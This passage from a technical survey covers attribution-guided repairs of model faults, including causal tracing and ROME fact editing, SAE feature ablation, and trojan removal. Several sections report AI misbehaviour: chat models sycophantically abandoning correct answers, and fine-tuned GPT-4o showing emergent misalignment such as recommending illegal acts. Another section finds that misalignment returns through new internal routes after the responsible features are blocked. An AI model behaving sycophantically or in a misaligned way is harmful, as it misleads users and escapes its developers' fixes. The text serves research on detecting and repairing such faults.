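Even a penalty that works may be unnecessary. Schramowski and colleagues compared their penalty with ordinary data augmentation on pictures of clothing where a square in one corner revealed the class. Without correction, test accuracy was 48%. Adding one copy of each picture with the square randomized raised it to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty. Both methods require knowing which pixels to target, but only the penalty requires attribution during training. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that a newer training method outperforms gradient penalties on three datasets with strong spurious cues, so results from the older penalties may understate how much marked inputs can help.

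*Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (Chai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to decide which new pictures to create. Its method, AACA, works on a classifier for 12 kinds of indoor scene. In one example, the model misclassifies an art studio as a museum, and the saliency map highlights a leather bag. Crowd workers look at the picture and its map, then name the misleading object (the bag) and an object the model should have used (a camera). An image generator then makes pictures of art studios containing cameras. AACA keeps the generated pictures that the model is least certain about and that least resemble the misleading objects, and retrains the model on them.

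Adding 1,500 new pictures with AACA raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%. Adding the same number of existing pictures by active learning, which picks examples with uncertain model predictions, raised it to 88.08%, and generated pictures based on objects suggested by GPT-4 raised it to 87.42%. AACA beat several ordinary kinds of augmentation at this size, but active learning was slightly ahead with only 500 pictures.

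It is less clear whether the saliency maps caused the improvement. When Chai and colleagues skipped the final selection and added the generated pictures directly, accuracy was 86.44%, lower than with either the original model or the version that used GPT-4's suggestions. The selection step uses both the model's uncertainty and the misleading objects found with the maps, and the published comparison doesn't separate their effects. Having the workers name objects without seeing the maps would be a useful control.

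The workers' pictures also came from the validation set, and adding the generated pictures made the mix of objects in the training data more like that set's. This may explain part of the improvement, even if leather bags still mislead the model. Putting bags into pictures of art studios would directly test whether they do.

Group reweighting does not use attribution. It divides the training data by class and cue, for example into horses with and without a tag and other animals with and without one. *$A^2$* (2026) summarizes the main variants. GroupDRO minimizes the model's loss on whichever group it does worst on. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group. JTT needs no group labels. It trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The method *$A^2$* itself proposes instead acts on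 the input, before the cue enters the model's representation.

Deep Feature Reweighting takes little compute, but the smallest group limits how much data it can use, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. If only ten horses lack the tag, a balanced set of four groups has just 40 pictures. If every horse has the tag, no balanced set exists. In that case, randomizing the cue can still work, and so can a penalty, as it did on the digits with gray squares.

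Attribution may also help by producing the group labels. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) starts with a few pictures known to contain a cue, learns the cue's direction from them, and uses it to find affected pictures that the first search missed. A developer could give those labels to a reweighting method without penalizing any attribution.

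## Editing the weights that attribution points to

All of these repairs except suppression involve further training, usually with marked or specially chosen pictures. Editing only the parts that a behavior depends on should need less data and disturb the rest of the model less. Researchers have studied such edits most closely for facts in language models, such as which city a landmark is in.

Editing the weights that attribution points to often works. But the best-known method for locating a fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and edits at random places sometimes work about as well as edits at attributed ones. Attribution has been more useful when it estimated the effect of the specific repair the developer planned to make.

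### Tracing a fact

A language model keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. Each layer updates this state by adding the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP, a small network that processes one token at a time.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which states matter when a model recalls a fact. It is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

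1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a high probability. The researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace the state at one layer and one token with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

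They repeat the last step for every layer and token. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of a state are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the right answer. In a trace of this prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state brought it back to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total.

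Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring an MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

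"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested the role of the MLPs by restoring a hidden state while holding the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so it had worked only because later MLPs processed those states. This supports the idea that MLPs recall facts. It also means that a large tracing effect at a layer doesn't show that the layer's own weights contain the fact.

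### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues then built an editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), on this result. It changes one weight matrix $W$, the second of the two in an MLP. ROME treats this matrix as a memory that receives a key $k$, which identifies the subject, and returns a value $v = Wk$, which contains what the model recalls about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

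1. It finds the key. The model reads "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, and ROME averages the input to $W$ at the last token of the name. This gives $k_*$.
2. It finds the value. ROME searches for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still knows what kind of thing it is. No weights have changed yet.
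3. It edits the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

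If the fraction is 0.05 for another tower, the edit changes that tower's output 5% as much as it changes the Space Needle's. ROME uses the edit that changes the outputs for existing keys least overall.

Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they wrote for this purpose. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts for which the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer was still more probable.

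| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method in the comparison that did well on all three measures. The "knowledge neurons" method, also guided by attribution, picks neurons by a gradient-based score and rewrites their weights, but it barely changed the answers.

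ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still answer "the Space Needle" when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark.

To check the location found by tracing, Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and its edits carried over to paraphrases best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Tracing and editing therefore agreed on average, but this doesn't show that tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it.

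### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model already knew. The researchers traced each fact, restoring five neighboring MLP layers at a time, and took the largest effect at any token as the effect for that layer. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. The rewrite score measured success:

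$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5.

Edits were generally no more successful at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers outside 4 to 9, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although editing within layers 4 to 9 generally works.

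The researchers also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

One objection to that comparison is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. ROME's failure at the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%.

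Further experiments weaken the objection. The researchers used three more editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads ROME's edit over several layers, and fine-tuning either one layer or five adjacent layers, with a limit on how far the weights could change. They also varied the task, as shown here for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Task | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
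| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer that the model gave in the corrupted run |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when noise hides the subject |

Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average. That left much for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The result for erasure is especially surprising, since removing a fact would seem to require finding it. The researchers found similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other measures of success, and a localization method that sets states to zero. All of these experiments used short English statements of fact and models that are small by current standards.

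Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success when fact forcing was done by fine-tuning. There they explained about 3 additional percentage points of the variance in success, a statistically significant effect, compared with 1.5 points in the other experiments. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and has the same goal of recovering the right answer, so some relationship is to be expected. But the relationship has little practical use, and even here a developer would do better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

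### Overriding a fact from another layer

An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't hold the fact because each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and no other layer affects the answer. Seattle's score is then 5. An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, although layers 16 to 20 still favor Seattle as strongly as before. (In a real model, the edit would also change the input to those layers, so they might not behave as before.)

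The researchers propose this kind of override as an explanation but leave it to others to test. They note one difficulty, which is that swapping a language model's layers usually damages it badly, suggesting that it matters where information enters.

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing may correctly show where a fact is stored, even though a new fact could be stored in many other layers. Tracing also contributed to ROME's general design by pointing to MLPs and the last token of the subject, but it doesn't provide a reason to prefer one layer over another for a particular fact.

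One defense of causal tracing is that it is meant to show which hidden states carry information about a fact, which is a different question from which weights to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* accepts this defense and regards the traces as informative about how models recall facts. But the defense also implies that a trace alone doesn't justify editing the layer it identifies.

An edit might work by overriding a fact stored elsewhere, so a successful edit is also weaker evidence of where the fact was stored. If edits work at nearly every layer, success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was there. Wang and Veitch reached the same conclusion about truthfulness after finding that optimized edits at random attention heads often worked as well as those at heads chosen by a probe.

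Their experiment allowed the random heads one advantage. Each edit adds the following to the output of a layer:

$$(a^{\top}o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of chosen heads, $W_h$ maps head $h$'s output into the hidden state, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. The edit writes only through the heads in $S$, but its strength, $a^{\top}o$, can depend on every head, so an edit "at" one random head can use information from the other 31. A stricter test would also restrict $a$ to the heads in $S$.

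The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", though they don't consider the advantage rigorous evidence of this. They still warn against monitoring only a few heads for truthfulness, because changes elsewhere can alter the model's answers.

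### Sycophancy heads and bias neurons

Attribution can still improve a repair even if the repair would also work elsewhere in the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, 2024) studied a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They replaced each attention head's output with its output on a version of the prompt in which the user agreed, and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to apologize. About 4% of the heads had a noteworthy effect.

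They then fine-tuned only those heads. For Llama-2-13B, a chat model from Meta, they chose the top 64 heads and compared them with five random sets of 64. The table also includes LoRA, which trains small added matrices and needs no attribution.

| Training | Stood by its answer | Kept its correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 18.89% |
| All weights | 61.55% | 84.06% |
| LoRA | 70.04% | 79.66% |
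| 64 random heads (average) | 60.11% | 74.05% |
| 64 attributed heads | 71.92% | 86.72% |

Training random heads produced 81% of the improvement in kept answers that training the attributed heads did (55.2 of 67.8 points). The attributed heads' lead of 12.7 points was 2.7 times the standard deviation of the random sets, so the choice of heads probably helped. Their lead in how often the model stood by its answer was 1.6 standard deviations, which is weaker evidence. Accuracy after the challenge differed even less, at 47.55% for the attributed heads and 45.90% for the random ones.

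Chen and colleagues emphasize that fine-tuning all the weights harmed other abilities, while their method mostly did not. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 33.9% to 25.3%, while training the attributed heads raised it to 35.5%. But LoRA raised it to 37.9%, so a developer doesn't need attribution to avoid this damage. The comparison with full fine-tuning is also uneven, because the attributed heads received 240 training steps and the full model received 120.

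The best result for standing by answers, 86.33%, came from applying LoRA to the attributed heads alone. The researchers didn't report results for LoRA on random heads, which would show whether the choice of heads was responsible. The benefit was fairly specific to this form of sycophancy. On other tests, the rate at which the model repeated the user's opinions fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, looked for smaller targets. They asked models to complete sentences such as "The Gender of this lonely person is" and measured the gap between the probabilities of "female" and "male". Their score for a neuron is a version of integrated gradients:

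$$\mathrm{IG}^2 = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\bigl|P(d_1 \mid \alpha\bar{w}) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha\bar{w})\bigr|}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

where $w$ is the neuron's activity, $\bar{w}$ is its actual value, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two groups. The integral follows the gap as the neuron's activity rises from zero to $\bar{w}$.

In one test with negative adjectives, setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero reduced the gap between the genders by 22.98%, and doubling their activity increased it by 29.05%. Doing the same to random neurons had very little effect. This is good evidence that the highest-scoring neurons contribute to the gap, although more than three quarters of it remained after they were set to zero. It is weaker evidence of a general reduction in bias, because the test measured the same quantity that the score was designed to explain. Liu and colleagues also report greater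 fairness on StereoSet, a separate benchmark, with little loss of language ability.

One study compared RoBERTa, an older language model, with FairBERTa, a version that other researchers had trained on less stereotyped text. The number of high-scoring "bias neurons" hardly differed, but in FairBERTa many were in the earliest layers instead of the last ones. A developer who judged the training by counting these neurons would have seen almost no progress.

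### Estimating the effect of many ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start from the question that an editor needs to answer: how would the output change if these parts were missing? Their method, COAR, removes a random 5% or 10% of a model's parts, records the output, and repeats this many times. For each example $z$, it then fits a linear model:

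$$f(z, C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

Here $C'$ is the set of removed parts, $f$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of part $i$.

Removing parts in random groups can reveal backups that removing them one at a time would miss, because some groups contain both a part and its backup. On a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, COAR's predictions of the outputs after removing new random groups of filters had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs. The best alternative, which removes one filter at a time, reached 0.34. COAR required a lot of computation, running 100,000 ablated versions of the network.

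To edit a model, Shah and colleagues compute these weights for a few target examples and a few reference examples. Without retraining, they then remove the parts whose absence should most change the model's outputs on the targets relative to the references. They tested this on five tasks. In one, removing three filters corrected the model's labeling of a ballpoint pen as "keyboard". They could correct every error in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. In a second task, CLIP's accuracy on objects with misleading written labels rose from 54% to 86%. The table shows the other three tasks, one of which used two datasets.

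| Task | Parts removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |
| Recognize waterbirds and landbirds on unusual backgrounds (worst group) | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| Recognize hair color in men and women (worst group) | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a planted blue square | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |

The hair-color edit cost 5% in overall accuracy, while the others had little effect on it.

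Shah and colleagues don't report removing the same number of randomly chosen parts in these tasks. In another of their experiments, though, removing a random 1% of the filters from a similar small network only slightly changed its accuracy and outputs. The blue-square repair also removed about 1% but raised accuracy from 37% to 84%, so the choice of parts almost certainly mattered. It is less clear that COAR was needed to choose them, because the researchers' comparison with attribution methods that need less compute covered predicting outputs but not editing. They describe the improvements for the worst groups as comparable to those from specialized training methods.

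### Choosing a layer for a particular edit

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to choose which layer of an image classifier to edit. The edit is a rank-one change like ROME's, and it makes a picture with a planted logo produce the same internal activity as a clean copy. Earlier work usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues instead score every layer by applying integrated gradients along the path from the altered picture to the clean one, then combining the result with the direction of the planned edit, $C^{-1}k_*$. They edit the layer with the highest score, check the model, and repeat if necessary.

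The table compares this with editing only the last layer. For trojans, it shows how often the logo caused the planted wrong answer. For spurious cues, it shows how much higher accuracy was on pictures with the cue than on clean ones. Lower values are better for both.

| Fault | No edit | Last layer | Attributed layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, CIFAR-10 | 99.94% | 2.57% | 1.34% |
| Trojan, ImageNet | 87.24% | 3.01% | 1.61% |
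| Spurious logo, ImageNet | 10.41 points | 6.25 points | 4.17 points |
| Colored patches, skin lesions | 26.00 points | 4.50 points | 1.50 points |

On the trojans, editing the fixed last layer worked nearly as well as editing layers selected by attribution, so most of the improvement came from the edit itself. Attribution made a bigger difference with another logo on ImageNet, where the trojan still succeeded 15.24% of the time after last-layer edits and 6.15% after attributed ones. The attributed version can edit several layers in turn, which may explain some of its advantage. Repeated edits at random layers would test this, but the comparison doesn't include them.

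A separate experiment by Yang and colleagues provides better evidence about the score. They edited 12 networks one layer at a time and ranked the results. The attribution score identified the best layer to edit in nine of the 12. Each network had between 8 and 16 candidate layers, so random guessing would have found the best layer in about one network.

This success is compatible with the failure of causal tracing. The choice of layer affected the result in both cases, but causal tracing measures how much a state helps the model recall the old fact, regardless of which edit follows, while Yang and colleagues' score approximates how much a specific edit at a specific layer would change the output. The score requires a clean copy of at least one affected picture, so a developer can use it only after finding the cue.

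## Removing or steering internal features

SAE features usually come with a readable description, so a developer can look through the features that attribution ranks highest, decide which ones the model shouldn't be using, and remove only those, without needing corrected examples. A person can't tell what a layer or an attention head stands for, so anyone who edits one has to trust its attribution score.

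In the best-known success, this approach repaired a classifier that had learned gender instead of profession, although deleting gendered words from the text worked about as well. Attribution is also better than comparing activity levels at finding features that influence bad behavior, but most of that evidence comes from steering experiments, not finished repairs. Another internal edit reduced hiring bias where prompts had failed, but it didn't use attribution.

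### From a score to an edit

An SAE rewrites the model's activity $x$ at one layer and token as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding up a feature's attribution scores over all the tokens in a text, and averaging over many texts, gives a ranking.

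Ablating a feature subtracts $f_i v_i$ and leaves everything else in place, including the error term, so it can only remove what is present. Steering acts at every token, whether or not the feature is active there, and can push the feature's activity to values that never occur in ordinary use. Neither method changes information about the same concept in other features or in the error term.

### A classifier that learned gender

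In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested feature removal on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses, using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender as well as profession, and a classifier that used only gender would make no training errors. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

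The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The repair, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Attribution ranks the SAE features by their effect on the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data. This left 67 features above the threshold.
2. A person reads the texts that activate each feature most and the words whose probability it changes most, then judges whether the feature is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. One of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
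3. The researcher ablates the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, the classifier trains further on the same biased data, with those features still missing.

The table shows results on the balanced test set, in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
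| No repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With further training, SHIFT nearly matched the oracle without balanced labels. The concept bottleneck, which gives the classifier only measures of how closely a text matches a list of concepts, did worse.

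Two rows of the table come from methods with an unfair advantage, because they used the balanced labels to find and ablate the units that contributed most to recognizing gender. Ablating features this way gave the same overall accuracy as relying on a person's judgment, but lower accuracy on the worst group. Ablating neurons this way gave a much weaker repair. Marks and colleagues also planned to have a person judge the neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Working with features rather than neurons therefore made a real difference. Attribution helped by cutting the list to 67 features, few enough for a person to read.

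### Deleting the gendered words

A critique of this experiment, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows that much simpler repairs also work. Ten of the 55 ablated features belonged to the SAE at the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but hasn't yet used its context. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated. Most of the benefit for the worst group therefore came from features that respond to particular words.

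That suggests deleting the words. In the critique's experiment, a new classifier trained on an early layer reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, after pronouns and gendered titles were removed from the biased biographies. This is as good as SHIFT with further training, and it requires no SAE or attribution. The result depended on the layer, and word deletion reached only 86.5% at the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

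*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* attributes this reliance more to the dataset than to the method. SHIFT does have the advantage that a developer can discover the unwanted cue by reading the features, without knowing it in advance. But anyone who reads a few of these biographies will notice that all the nurses are women. A better test would use a cue that no list of words captures, such as a reward model's preference for flattering answers over correct ones. Until SHIFT passes such a test, we can't rule out that it worked here only because it amounted to deleting words.

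### When the top-ranked features do useful work

In SHIFT, a person could veto a feature before it was ablated. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested what happens without that step. They asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race, gender or level of education to professions, and a race or gender to names. Matching names to a race or gender is a legitimate ability that the repair should preserve.

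They ranked features in two ways. Attribution estimated how much each feature raised the probability of the model's answer, while correlation measured how closely a feature's activity tracked a demographic label. They then ablated the top 100 features at each layer. To measure bias, they compared the model's answers $P$ with a reference distribution $R$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

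The reference was an even split for race and gender, and US labor statistics for education.

| Bias | Features ablated | Change in bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Attributed, from the name task | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race | Attributed, from the name task | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education | Attributed | +75.5% | – |
| Education | Correlated | −30.7% | – |

Attribution gave the best balance between reducing bias and preserving accuracy for race and gender. Ablating correlated features from the race and profession task lowered name accuracy by 14.5% and barely reduced bias. The improvement for gender is tiny, though. A 6.1% reduction on the bias measure would take a model that assigned 90% of jobs to one gender down to about 89%.

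For education, removing the top 100 features by attribution made the model much worse, and it tended to answer "Bachelor's degree" whatever the job. This is probably because attribution finds any feature that makes the answer more likely, whether the feature reflects a stereotype or knowledge about the job. The ablation removed both kinds, so the model fell back on a common answer. A person reading the features might have kept the useful ones, but that would have been hard because many of the top features responded to formal or technical language instead of demographic words.

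### Persona features

Comparing bad behavior with good should separate the features that cause a fault from those that contribute to every answer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a version that had become broadly misaligned after they fine-tuned it on incorrect advice. Using an SAE with 2.1 million features, they found the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

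The most powerful feature activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" to the original GPT-4o produced a misalignment score of 57%, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters during pretraining and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it, which spreads the misalignment because those characters also behave badly in other ways.

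*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four models trained on bad advice. Only 7–27% of SAE features changed in activity, depending on the model and layer. Those that became more active included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and the pattern was clearest in the middle layers. The persona account therefore doesn't seem specific to GPT-4o.

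However, a feature's rise in activity was a poor guide to its effect. The toxic persona feature ranked 10th by rise in activity, and the features with the next strongest effects ranked 89th and 31st. Wang and colleagues therefore had to test 1,000 features by steering to find the most effective ones. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

### Comparing a bad answer with a good one

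In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compare two answers from the same model, so they don't need a second model. They look for prompts that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well, and collect one answer of each kind.

Let $a_t$ be the model's activity at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. Let $g_t(C)$ be the gradient, with respect to $a_t$, of the model's loss on answer $C$. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. The feature's attribution for that answer is

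$$\delta_{i,t}(C) = -\bigl(g_t(C)\cdot d_i\bigr)\bigl((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

A positive value means that the feature made the answer more probable. The final score subtracts the attribution for the good answer from the attribution for the bad one, then averages over the tokens in the prompt and over all the pairs:

$$\text{score}_i = \operatorname{mean}\bigl[\delta_{i,t}(C_{\text{bad}})-\delta_{i,t}(C_{\text{good}})\bigr]$$

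Both answers follow the same prompt, so $a_t$ is the same for both and only the gradients differ. Suppose that two features are each 2 units more active than average on a question about medicine. One encodes medicine and has a gradient of −0.3 for both answers. Its attribution is 0.6 for both, so its score is zero. The other encodes recklessness and has a gradient of −0.3 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. Its attributions are 0.6 and −0.2, so its score is 0.8. The subtraction filters out the feature that only makes the model talk about medicine. Removing features of that kind did the damage in the education experiment.

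The score uses a single gradient, so it can miss a saturated feature. It also covers only the prompt, so it can miss a feature that becomes active only while the model writes its answer. Finally, it requires the model to produce both good and bad answers to the same prompt, so there is nothing to compare if the model always gives the bad answer.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faults. They used 35 pairs of answers for emergent misalignment in a model trained on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs for undesirable validation, in which a model endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In each case they took the 100 features with the highest scores and the 100 whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a separate well-behaved one. They steered with every feature in both lists, subtracting it from the faulty model and adding it to the well-behaved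 one. GPT-5 graded the misalignment answers.

For both faults and in both directions, the list chosen by attribution contained more features that changed the behavior than the list chosen by activity differences, and the average change was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also plotted the typical effect of random features for comparison. This is good evidence that attribution picks better targets, and 35 pairs of answers is a small amount of data. It is less clear whether better targets lead to a better repair, because the experiment didn't compare steering with a prompt or with more training.

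The same feature ranked first for both faults. It responds to emotionally charged political writing and is associated with words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "evil". Adding it to the well-behaved models caused a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation, more than any other feature in either list. The attribution was informative because a developer might not have guessed that the two faults shared a feature. But suppressing a feature this general could also affect legitimate writing, such as a campaign speech.

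### Why steering isn't yet a repair

These experiments use steering mainly to check that a feature has a causal effect. The 53% and 40% figures measure how much harm one feature can do to a good model, not how much of a bad model's fault disappears when that feature is removed.

Steering can also make a model's answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues chose the strongest setting for each feature that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, a reasonable limit for an experiment but far too high for a product. And one feature may control only part of the problem. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods, while adding one of the sarcasm features did increase falsehoods. No misaligned model's pattern of bad behavior matched any single feature.

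The most promising result comes from features that became less active after bad-advice training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the feature whose activity fell the most, which is strongly active at the start of every assistant reply and on explanatory web pages. Steering to restore its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent. The other features that realigned the models all increased incoherence.

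This is much closer to a usable repair, though OpenAI found the feature by comparing activity, not by attribution. The tests also don't show what else would change if the steering were always on. Steering toward the feature produced "clear, neutral, practical advice", while steering away from it produced creative and whimsical answers, so a model permanently steered toward it might write duller fiction.

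A small amount of fine-tuning can also fix emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that training on insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples cut its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut it to 0.5%. Someone who only wants to fix emergent misalignment therefore has little reason to examine the model's internal features, although persona features may help explain why so few examples are enough. These features can also help screen training data before a fault appears.

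### Blocking features during training

Steering has to continue as long as the model is in use. An alternative is concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. It removes unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning, so that the training can't use them. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* lists it among the follow-ups to SHIFT that had promising results on more complex data, but describes the settings as fairly toy.

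*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by adding a penalty during fine-tuning that blocks a chosen set of SAE features. The penalty reliably suppressed the misalignment in training runs with one pass through the data, but the misalignment could return with longer training.

The features might have changed meaning during training, or the model might have learned to produce the same behavior through directions outside the blocked set. To find out which, the researchers patched hidden states from the original model into the model in which the behavior had returned. The results suggested that the model had developed new routes to the behavior in the layers up to and including the one where the penalty was applied.

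This makes attribution less useful to a developer who plans to keep training. The chosen features may well have caused the misalignment at the time, but blocking them led further training to produce it in another way. A test after one pass would have missed the misalignment's return.

### Hiring decisions

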